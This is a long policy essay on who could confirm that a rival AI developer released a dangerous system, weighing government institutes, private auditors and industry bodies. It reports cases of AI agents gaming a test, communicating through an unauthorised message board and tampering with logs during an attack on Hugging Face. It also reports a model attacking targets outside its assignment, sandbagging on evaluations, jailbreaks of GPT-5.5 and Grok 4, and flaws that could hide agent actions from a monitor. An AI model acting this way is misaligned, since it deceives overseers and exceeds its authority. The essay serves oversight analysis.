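CAISI has had little protection from politics. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. It had realised he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director has been acting head since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think it could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money.

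It is reasonable to worry about a company's former employees judging it or its rivals, but asking staff to stay out of cases about their former employers would be a better rule than excluding everyone who has worked at a leading developer. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. An institute that excluded them all would lose many of the people who understand the models best.

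The government's treatment of Anthropic in June 2026 shows how little technical findings can matter. The Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's most advanced models off the market for nearly three weeks. CAISI seems to have tested one of them only days before. Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little influence and that the outcome depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. News accounts differ on the reason for the controls. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* gives national security concerns, while Financial Express mentions a dispute involving the Pentagon. If OpenAI had asked the government that month to confirm that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, a confirmation would have been hard to trust even if it was correct.

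Nobody outside the government knows what standard it would apply, either. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who now works at OpenAI, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the supposedly voluntary testing programme had become a licensing system, and that even the administration did not know how a company could pass. The White House finished a testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it later refused to release key documents about the framework, despite an earlier agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. A developer cannot check whether a confirmer has judged "comparable safeguards" consistently if the confirmer keeps its criteria secret.

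National rivalry affects which models CAISI writes about. Its mandate singles out adversaries' systems, and the assessments it has published this year include GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It also evaluated Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with the UK institute. The two institutes found that the model's safeguards did not block offensive cyber work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI focuses on Chinese models partly because anyone can test an open-weight model without asking permission. But the US administration has also been looking for ways to restrict Chinese open models, and a finding that they are dangerous would support that policy. CAISI would therefore be more likely to produce false triggers about Chinese developers and missed triggers about American ones. Joint evaluations with the UK would reduce this bias but not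 remove it, because the two countries are close allies.

An institute would also take risks by ruling against a domestic company. The company could withdraw from its voluntary agreement and lobby against the institute's budget. The company would have allies in government, since the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth. CAISI's mandate also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A public finding that an American company had released a dangerous system would give those governments a good argument for regulation.

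The UK institute seems more secure, but it too is close to the government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. The country's most important developer is Google DeepMind, which is American-owned but based in London. A finding against it would test both the research agreement and the government's wish to attract AI investment. The European Commission appoints the head of the AI Office. The EU has fewer leading developers to protect, but most of the companies the office would judge are American, so any serious ruling could become part of a trade dispute with Washington.

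US policy in the autumn of 2026 did little to strengthen CAISI. On September 29 Trump and leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal monitoring teams, independent external assessments and board committees to follow up on problems, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reported that Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence and gave it 120 days to recommend a federal response. Its recommendations may yet lead to a larger role for CAISI.

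### Correcting the rival instead

Using any of these bodies as a confirmer invites an obvious objection. If a government institute finds that a company has released a dangerous system without adequate safeguards, the government should make that company fix it, not let a second company lower its safeguards too.

The objection is strongest in the EU. The AI Office could order the rival to improve its safeguards or take the model off the European market, and the threat of a fine would give other companies a reason not to follow the rival's example. The Office also could not excuse the invoking developer from its own legal duties, because the Act requires each developer of a systemic-risk model to assess and reduce the risks, with no exception for when a competitor fails to do so. A confirmation from the Office would therefore help OpenAI only with the parts of its framework that go beyond European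 law.

CAISI and AISI have no power to correct a rival, but they can pass their findings to an authority that does. A supporter of outside confirmation would therefore be only partly right to answer the objection by saying that the institutes lack this power. The June restrictions on Anthropic showed that the US government can stop a domestic release when it wants to. For a closed model from an American company, the government could often correct the rival within weeks, so it would make little sense for other developers to relax their safeguards in the meantime.

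Open-weight models are different because no government can delete the copies that people have already downloaded, though the EU can fine the developer and stop companies from offering the model in Europe, and the US can restrict access to it. The invoking developer then has a much better argument that circumstances have permanently changed. But a government might still get the next version released with better safeguards, or help potential victims defend themselves. A reasonable rule would be to try correction first and allow relaxation only for the risk that remains.

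Part of the objection applies even to an institute that can do nothing about a rival except publish its findings. When AISI now publishes a finding that a model's safeguards are weak, the main effect is to warn people and embarrass the developer. If the same finding allowed OpenAI to weaken its own safeguards, AISI would have a reason to soften, delay or withhold it. The public would then know less about dangerous models than it does now, which seems a serious loss.

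New laws could make correction easier. *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for a legal power to block or reverse the release of models that fail mandatory safety tests. On November 30 he went further, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), and proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and a power to stop a model's training or deployment if its abilities pass certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards. Under such a law, the government would block the rival's release, and an American company would seldom meet the relaxation trigger.

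Amodei also argued that one company retreating from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. He was arguing for binding rules, but the point also counts against relaxation triggers, because a developer that loosens its safeguards in response to a rival's retreat becomes the second to do so. thezvi agrees that government testing and auditing are needed but doubts that they will have any "teeth", and wants Anthropic to explain how to give them some. The same doubt applies to a confirmer, which would have to be willing to say no to a powerful company.

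Several bills would move in this direction:

- The FRONTIER Act would require developers to submit new models to independent evaluators.
- A draft by Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar would let the Commerce Secretary subject new models to safety tests before release, according to InfoCom.
- The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's tasks into law and raise its funding to $20 million.
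- A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license private auditors, but would not force developers to follow the auditors' recommendations.

A statutory basis would make it harder for a president to sideline CAISI, though it would not by itself prevent him from choosing a compliant director. The power in the Senate draft would do more to answer the objection, provided the Secretary could also stop a model that failed its tests. The chances of a strong law are uncertain. Democrats won large majorities in the November elections, and Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. For now, CAISI will probably have to rely on persuasion.

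*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains that California's 2025 AI law lets companies design their own risk management but empowers government bodies to verify their claims about it. A state agency that had checked a rival's claims about its safeguards would have useful evidence for whoever had to confirm an unsafe release, although trade secrets might prevent the agency from sharing all of it.

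### Whether an institute would accept the task

None of the three bodies is known to have received such a request, so their answers must be inferred. The UK institute would probably refuse. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK's AI minister said the institute tests leading systems with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". Certifying that a company may lower its protections would be close to the opposite. A later attack using that company's model would also badly damage the institute, whose influence depends on its reputation.

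CAISI might be more willing to confirm such a release, at least for Chinese models, because it already assesses them and has a mandate to serve American industry. Unfortunately, those are also the cases where the US government would most welcome a finding against the developer. The AI Office would have to explain why it was certifying the rival's failure when it had the power to correct it.

An institute could publish what a model can do, how well its safeguards held up and who can get it, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2. Developers could then cite the results without the institute having to approve anything. OpenAI could promise not to invoke section 4.3 without such a report. That would clarify what "rigorously confirm" means and make a pretext harder to defend. The institute would also have less reason to withhold bad news than if it had a formal power of approval, though it would still have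 some.

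## The case for private auditors or an industry body

Private evaluators do not answer to a president or a commerce department, and some of them know frontier models about as well as anyone outside the companies that build them. The nonprofit METR measures what AI agents can do and investigates their misbehaviour. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive or sabotage their developers. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, builds tools for examining how models behave. Goodfire, a company, studies the inner workings of models.

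These evaluators can also examine the internal systems of several competing developers, which the invoking developer cannot. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved the non-public information that went into the public report. An evaluator with such access could compare two companies' safeguards from direct knowledge, although it might not be free to tell one company what it learned at the other.

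Developers may take this advantage away. They worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), a Reuters story in The Indian Express. A measure under discussion in October would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR could still send different people to each company if the rule applied only to individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, no embedded assessor could compare two companies' current systems.

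### OpenAI's embedded assessments

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer, with access to some of its internal models, records and staff. On September 12, 2026, Altman promised such evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, matching a pledge by Anthropic. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase. thezvi sets out what each will do:

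- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting OpenAI's controls, whether tough testing brings out such behaviour, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would give them away.
- METR will look for behaviour that OpenAI did not intend in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on further agreement.
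- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides intend a follow-on of about eight weeks in early 2027.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if it can establish the information independently or if OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can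 suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

These terms would be awkward for an organization investigating OpenAI's conduct. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that OpenAI had switched off a filter before a release. Apollo would have to find evidence elsewhere or ask OpenAI to confirm a fact that might let a competitor relax its own safeguards. A refusal would be informative, but it would hardly be rigorous confirmation.

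Critics say the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no settled standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

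OpenAI had also recently fired three safety employees, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for outside investigators. Justified or not, the dismissals will probably make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

For a relaxation trigger, what the assessors examine matters even more than how much access they have. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards for models during training and internal use. A competitor invoking the trigger would need to know whether OpenAI's released product could help someone make a weapon or break into a network, and whether the filters would stop them. The November agreements do not seem to assign anyone to answer those questions. As thezvi points out, they also do not assign anyone to check whether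 OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic's October agreement with METR is closer to what both companies promised. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

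Anthropic did not offer these terms from the start. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It still reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, but it needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings. Its publication rights are much weaker than METR's, even though its subject is the closest to a relaxation trigger. Anthropic says it will consider expanding those rights after the review. For now, if OpenAI wanted to cite weaknesses in Anthropic's biological safeguards, it could learn what SecureBio had found only with Anthropic's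 permission.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

The best-known outside finding about a developer's conduct concerns a July 2026 attack in which AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, during a cybersecurity test. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated how the agents had behaved. They published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on August 26, about six weeks after the attack.

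Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, running in separate test environments, communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. The agents developed a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours, as Greenblatt (2026) summarised it, and then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats. They also tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI had reported in July that its agents broke in to steal the test solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026), but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the scorer worked. The outside investigators therefore found something that OpenAI had missed or got wrong in its first account.

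They had little time. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output Greenblatt described as often incomplete, wrong or overconfident. OpenAI also decided which days counted as part of the incident.

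OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report and removed non-public data, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian account of Reuters' reporting. The researchers said the main conclusions had survived. They also state in the report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted no additional information important to those conclusions. This is reassuring about the content, but a confirmer could not let a company edit the emphasis of a report that would be used against it.

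The investigation established what had happened but did not rule on whether OpenAI had crossed a capability threshold or whether its safeguards were comparable to other developers'. Another METR and Redwood project came closer to such a ruling. Between July 21 and August 11, each sent a researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026).

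OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on October 22. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. A competitor reading the summary would have learned that the monitoring had been weak in July, but not whether it was still weak in October.

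### Who pays, and who can end the contract

Anthropic's rules for external review of its Risk Reports are a good standard for judging the independence of whoever confirms a dangerous release. Under section 3.6 of its policy, Anthropic looks for reviewers with significant experience in evaluating dangerous capabilities and with incentives to be candid. A team that would lose all its income and standing if Anthropic and its peers stopped working with it should not qualify. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have a close personal relationship with anyone at the company.

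METR does fairly well on these criteria. It accepts no payment for its assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Its money comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies including the UK's AISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. It is therefore not completely separate from governments. METR also depends on developers for access it can't get elsewhere. If OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew that access, METR could still test public models, but its work would lose much of its value.

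According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally charges the companies it works for a market rate. Its fee does not depend on the outcome, and it refuses separate grants and investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not help evaluate it. These rules are sensible, but an evaluator that follows them may still want the client to hire it again.

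Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would have more difficulty. Anthropic chose it in September as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* (2026). Accenture also has a business group, formed with Anthropic in 2025, that helps clients adopt Claude and would be hurt by a harsh report on it. Anthropic has not said that Faculty will serve as a reviewer under section 3.6, and given these ties, it probably shouldn't.

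Anthropic wrote its criteria for reviews of Anthropic, but a confirmer would need the same independence from both the rival and the company invoking the trigger. An auditor paid by the invoking developer has a reason to find that the trigger was met, while one that needs the rival's cooperation next year has a reason to find that it was not. An auditor that depends on both might avoid clear findings. These ties can become tangled. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which counts in its favour, but it would still be a poor choice to decide whether Anthropic's safeguards are worse than OpenAI's.

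People also move between evaluators and developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's AI law, lists one contributor who has since joined Anthropic and another who has joined OpenAI. A cooling-off period would stop an evaluator from ruling in a company's favour and taking a job there the next month. Neither section 3.6 nor Apollo's published norms include one. OpenAI said in September that assessors should disclose conflicts of interest, but disclosure only helps if someone can act on it. In such a small field, a long ban would drive people away, so a one-year ban covering only the companies involved in a finding might be a reasonable compromise.

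Anthropic compares embedded evaluation to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the banks. But bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot replace one it dislikes. Private auditors could get some of the same protection if developers paid into a common fund and someone else chose the auditor for each case. The developers would also have to give up their right to end the arrangement while a case was open.

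### What a reviewer may do under section 3.6

Anthropic gives external reviewers of its Risk Report better terms than Apollo has at OpenAI. It sends them the report within a week of giving it to its Board and asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers see a version with almost no redactions. Apart from confidential information, they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

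A full review is compulsory only if the report covers "highly capable" models and Anthropic has redacted so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions apply. A reviewer can disagree but has no veto, and the Board may have approved the report before the reviewer's comments arrive.

Reviewers may also have to rely on evidence they cannot make public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 report, notes that the company's case relied substantially on non-public evidence, some of which METR had seen through other collaborations. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. The public would have to take a confirmer's word for any finding about a rival that relied on such evidence.

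About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer does not judge outcomes. It could perhaps check whether Anthropic had recorded its evidence before relying on a claim about competitors, but not whether the claim was true.

### Auditors under state law

The White House Accord calls for independent assessments but does not specify how to conduct them. РБК-Україна reports that more than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking that evaluators have full independence, broad access and protection from retaliation. For now, developers and evaluators negotiate most of these terms in private contracts. State law could replace some of those negotiations with fixed rules.

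The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before conducting audits the bill covers. The agency would publish information about them and accept reports of misconduct. The bill would also require auditors to give the audited company a report and forbid them to knowingly misrepresent material facts in it. An auditor chosen from this register to confirm a dangerous release would at least have a public record and something to lose by lying. Enrolment would not show that the auditor understood biological weapons or was independent of both companies.

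Under the original 2025 version of SB 813, a California bill, the state's attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models and could revoke the designation if an organisation lost its independence from the industry. A developer with a certified model would get some protection in lawsuits over harm the model caused. The certifier would assess the developer's precautions, which is much of what whoever confirms a dangerous release needs to know. But certification would be voluntary, so a rival with excellent safeguards might lack a certificate only because it had not applied.

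*Trust but Verify* notes that New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to California's 2025 law. A legal requirement for regular audits, in Illinois or elsewhere, would most help whoever had to confirm a rival's conduct when that rival did not want to cooperate. However, the auditor would still be reporting on its own client, and a competitor would need some right to use the findings.

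Lawsuits may also produce evidence. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026). A court can compel testimony that OpenAI could withhold from Apollo, though a judgment could easily take years.

### The Frontier Model Forum

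An industry body could choose the auditor or make the finding itself. The obvious candidate is the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft founded in 2023 and which Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. OpenAI (2023) described it as a venue for safety research and responsible development practices. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, capabilities of concern, and vulnerabilities in their models.

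The Forum's members employ many of the people who best understand frontier models, and they already have a channel for sharing sensitive information. They could agree on common tests and on what counts as comparable safeguards, which would make confirmation easier, whoever does it.

The Forum would be much less suitable as a judge. Its members all compete with one another, and several could benefit from a false finding that one company had released a dangerous system, because every member with a relaxation clause could cite it. The members might also protect each other, since any of them could be accused next, and reserve their harshest findings for companies outside the Forum. A Chinese developer such as Z.ai would have good reason to doubt that six American-owned competitors would judge it fairly.

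A case about boilers shows how relying on an industry body can go wrong. McDonnell & Miller dominated the American market for devices that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. In 1971 a smaller company, Hydrolevel, won an important customer from it. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler safety code. He and the committee's chairman helped draft a question to the society about devices like Hydrolevel's, and the chairman then drafted the society's answer, which implied that they were dangerous. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the letter to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law, even though the society did not stand to gain.

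The Forum could avoid the worst of this by only setting common definitions and leaving each case to people with no stake in any developer. METR staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The Forum could require any panel it appointed to meet a similar standard. The companies would still choose the panel's funders and members, unless they handed those choices to someone else too.

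### What antitrust law may forbid

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts generally condemn agreements between competitors to limit output, without asking whether a particular agreement had good effects. They are also reluctant to accept safety as an excuse for limiting competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work.

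Sharing facts about a hazard, or publishing a test that anyone can use, is much safer legally than agreeing on what companies will do next. In 1969 the US government sued the major American carmakers and their trade association, accusing them of agreeing not to compete on pollution controls. They settled without a trial. Competitors who used the Forum to agree to relax expensive safeguards might face a similar accusation.

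In autumn 2026 the leading AI companies disagreed about whether they needed an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. Amodei proposed that the US government consider one. He wanted the companies to coordinate on slowing development, which lawyers warned might count as an illegal restriction of output. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said no exemption was needed, InfoCom reports. He also said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a safety framework for several weeks.

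They may both be right, because the answer depends on what the companies want to do. A common test for biological capabilities probably doesn't need an exemption, but an agreement to delay the next generation of models might well need one. A promise from the current administration not to sue would only partly reassure the companies, since states and private companies can also bring antitrust cases. Private plaintiffs who win can usually recover three times their losses.

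Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, argued more generally that the leading developers' campaign for stricter safety could help them preserve their lead by letting them set the rules for everyone else. An exemption would make that easier if it covered standards that smaller companies could not afford to meet. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring open membership and government supervision.

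The case for an exemption is weak when the task is confirming a relaxation trigger. An independent panel that reported only on a rival's system, and let each developer decide for itself how to respond, would probably not need one. If competitors controlled the panel, the threat of a lawsuit would be one of their few reasons to be careful. Hydrolevel could sue over a misleading statement about its product, and an AI developer that the Forum had falsely accused should be able to do the same.

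## What an outsider can learn about a rival's system

How much evidence a confirmer can get depends largely on how the rival released its system. A company can publish a model's weights for anyone to download, sell access through an app or an API (an interface that lets customers' software send requests to the model), or keep the model for its own staff. The table shows how fully a confirmer could answer each of the four questions without the rival's cooperation.

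| Question | Downloadable weights | Public interface | Internal use only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system reach the threshold? | Largely answerable by testing | A dangerous result is good evidence, a harmless one is not | Needs the rival's models and records |
| Are its safeguards comparable? | Answerable for protections built into the model | Refusals and filters are partly testable; monitoring and security need records | Needs records |
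| Was it released? | Yes, from the day of publication | Usually clear, but a limited launch may need customer records | Known only from leaks or the rival's own statements |
| Did overall risk change? | Partly: nobody can recall the copies | Partly: price and availability are public, records of misuse are not | Hardly at all |

If a rival releases its model's weights for download, a confirmer can do nearly everything the rival can. OpenAI says its capability tests should reflect the access an attacker would have, which includes extra training if the company plans to release the weights. In 2025, it trained a version of gpt-oss, its own open-weight model, to be as harmful as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that even this version did not reach its "High" capability threshold, and compared it with other companies' open models. A confirmer could do the same with a rival's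 model. It could also test whether the rival had removed dangerous material from the training data, a protection that remains after the weights are downloaded, by measuring how much extra training it takes to restore the knowledge.

### Refusals and failed attacks

A confirmer using a public interface often can't tell whether a model is unable to do a task or is refusing to do it. Suppose the confirmer asks 100 questions about growing a dangerous virus, and the model answers 20 correctly and refuses the other 80. The same model without refusals could get anywhere from 20 to 100 right. The confirmer can ask about harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills, but then it has to argue that a model that can help with the harmless work can also help with the dangerous work. It can also try to get around the refusals, but methods that succeed sometimes make the answers worse.

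The model might also deliberately do badly on evaluations. OpenAI calls this sandbagging and studies it as a possible threat to its own evaluations. If OpenAI can't overcome the problem, it plans to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model could do. An outsider who knows little about how the rival trained its model would struggle to estimate that bound.

Testing the safeguards has a similar asymmetry, because one successful jailbreak proves that a hole exists, but many failures don't prove that there is none. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the tester can be about 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt is below 1%. But even a 1% chance per attempt would give an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and the attacker may be more skilled than the tester or know an unpublished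 trick.

An outsider who breaks through a rival's safeguards may still learn little about the product as it stands a month later. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how, after six hours of expert work, the UK's AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked across the dangerous cyber requests it tried. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. AISI couldn't verify the final configuration, so it couldn't say whether the released product was safe, even though it had far better access than a competitor would get.

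Account monitoring is harder to test because it happens on the company's own computers, often after the model has answered. A confirmer could open an account and behave like a would-be attacker. If the company closed the account within an hour, that would be decent evidence of monitoring. If nothing happened for a month, the company might have missed the account, recognised the tester, or decided to keep watching. Either way, the confirmer would not learn what share of real attackers the company catches. When METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, they had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI was expanding the monitoring system while they examined it, and their findings covered only the version in place on or before July 21.

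Nobody can lawfully test a company's protection against theft without its permission, because that would mean breaking into its network. A theft that becomes public shows that the security failed. If no theft is known, the security may be excellent, or a theft may have gone unnoticed. Transformer treated a leak involving Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026 as evidence that the company's security was not good enough for such dangerous capabilities. But leaks come to light by chance, and a confirmer that relied on them would tend to rule against companies that were unlucky or were honest about their leaks.

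### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, which OpenAI (2025) called a first-of-its-kind exercise. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies ran the tests through APIs, and each relaxed some of its own models' external safeguards to keep them from interfering.

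Each company found weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than its own models to help simulated users with harmful projects, including biological weapons. It thought that o3, a model trained to reason before answering, behaved about as well as its own models or better. VentureBeat also reported that reasoning models generally resisted jailbreaks well. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's when the two conflicted, but were somewhat easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models also refused up to 70% of questions in tests of factual accuracy.

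The results for GPT-4.1 did not prove that OpenAI had released a dangerous system without adequate safeguards, though a careless confirmer could have read them that way. OpenAI did not classify GPT-4.1 as High in biology, and the tests left out some of the protections its customers would encounter. The exercise mostly measured how models behaved in contrived situations. It did not establish whether any model reached either company's thresholds, how well the finished products could stop an attacker, how the companies monitored accounts, or how they protected their model weights.

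The companies also could not compare their models exactly. Each knew its own models better and had developed its tests while working on them, which may have given those models an advantage. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic said that designing test scenarios involves too many choices for any single team to explore them all. If OpenAI cited such tests against Anthropic, Anthropic could fairly ask whether different scenarios would have produced a different result. A confirmer could reduce this problem by running both companies' tests on both companies' models.

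A developer can also withdraw a competitor's access. On August 1, 2025, shortly before the results came out, news broke that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. That exception was sensible, but Anthropic could end it too, and might well do so if OpenAI intended to use the evaluation results to justify weaker safeguards.

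### What cooperation adds

OpenAI has given outside evaluators early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it had outside teams assess several risks, including offensive cyber skills and the ability to plan laboratory work, and let them use their own methods. Evaluators with this kind of access can find out what a model can do before the public can try it.

AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra shows how much an outsider's findings can depend on the version tested. OpenAI gave the institute a pre-release version with its cyber classifiers switched off. These are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. AISI reported in September 2026 that in simulated networks the model sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on, although nobody had asked it to. It did so several times as often as an earlier OpenAI model. A paying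 customer using the model with the classifiers on might never have seen this, because the classifiers could have blocked the work long before the model got that far.

The test provided strong evidence about what Astra could do and how it might misbehave, but none about how well the classifiers worked, because they were off. To judge whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, a confirmer would also need to test the model with the safeguards on, in the configuration customers get, and repeat the test after major changes. AISI published its results more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model, which would have been too late for a confirmer that had to rule on launch day.

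### The case of Grok 4

On July 9, 2025, Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4, then one of the most capable models in the world, without publishing a safety report. Eight days later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first product it treated as High in biology and chemistry. There is no sign that OpenAI considered using section 4.3, but it had just adopted expensive safeguards in an area where xAI seemed to have few. Suppose OpenAI had asked a confirmer at the end of July whether xAI had met the trigger.

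The confirmer could have answered the question about release immediately. Anyone could buy a subscription, and developers could use the API.

The confirmer could have made good progress in assessing Grok 4's capability. xAI had advertised leading results on academic benchmarks, and the confirmer could have asked the model standard test questions about virology and laboratory work. Refusals might not have been much of an obstacle. Within days of the launch, an anonymous tester reported on the forum LessWrong that Grok 4 had given apparently detailed instructions for making chemical weapons, with little or no persuasion. Experts would have had to check whether the instructions were correct.

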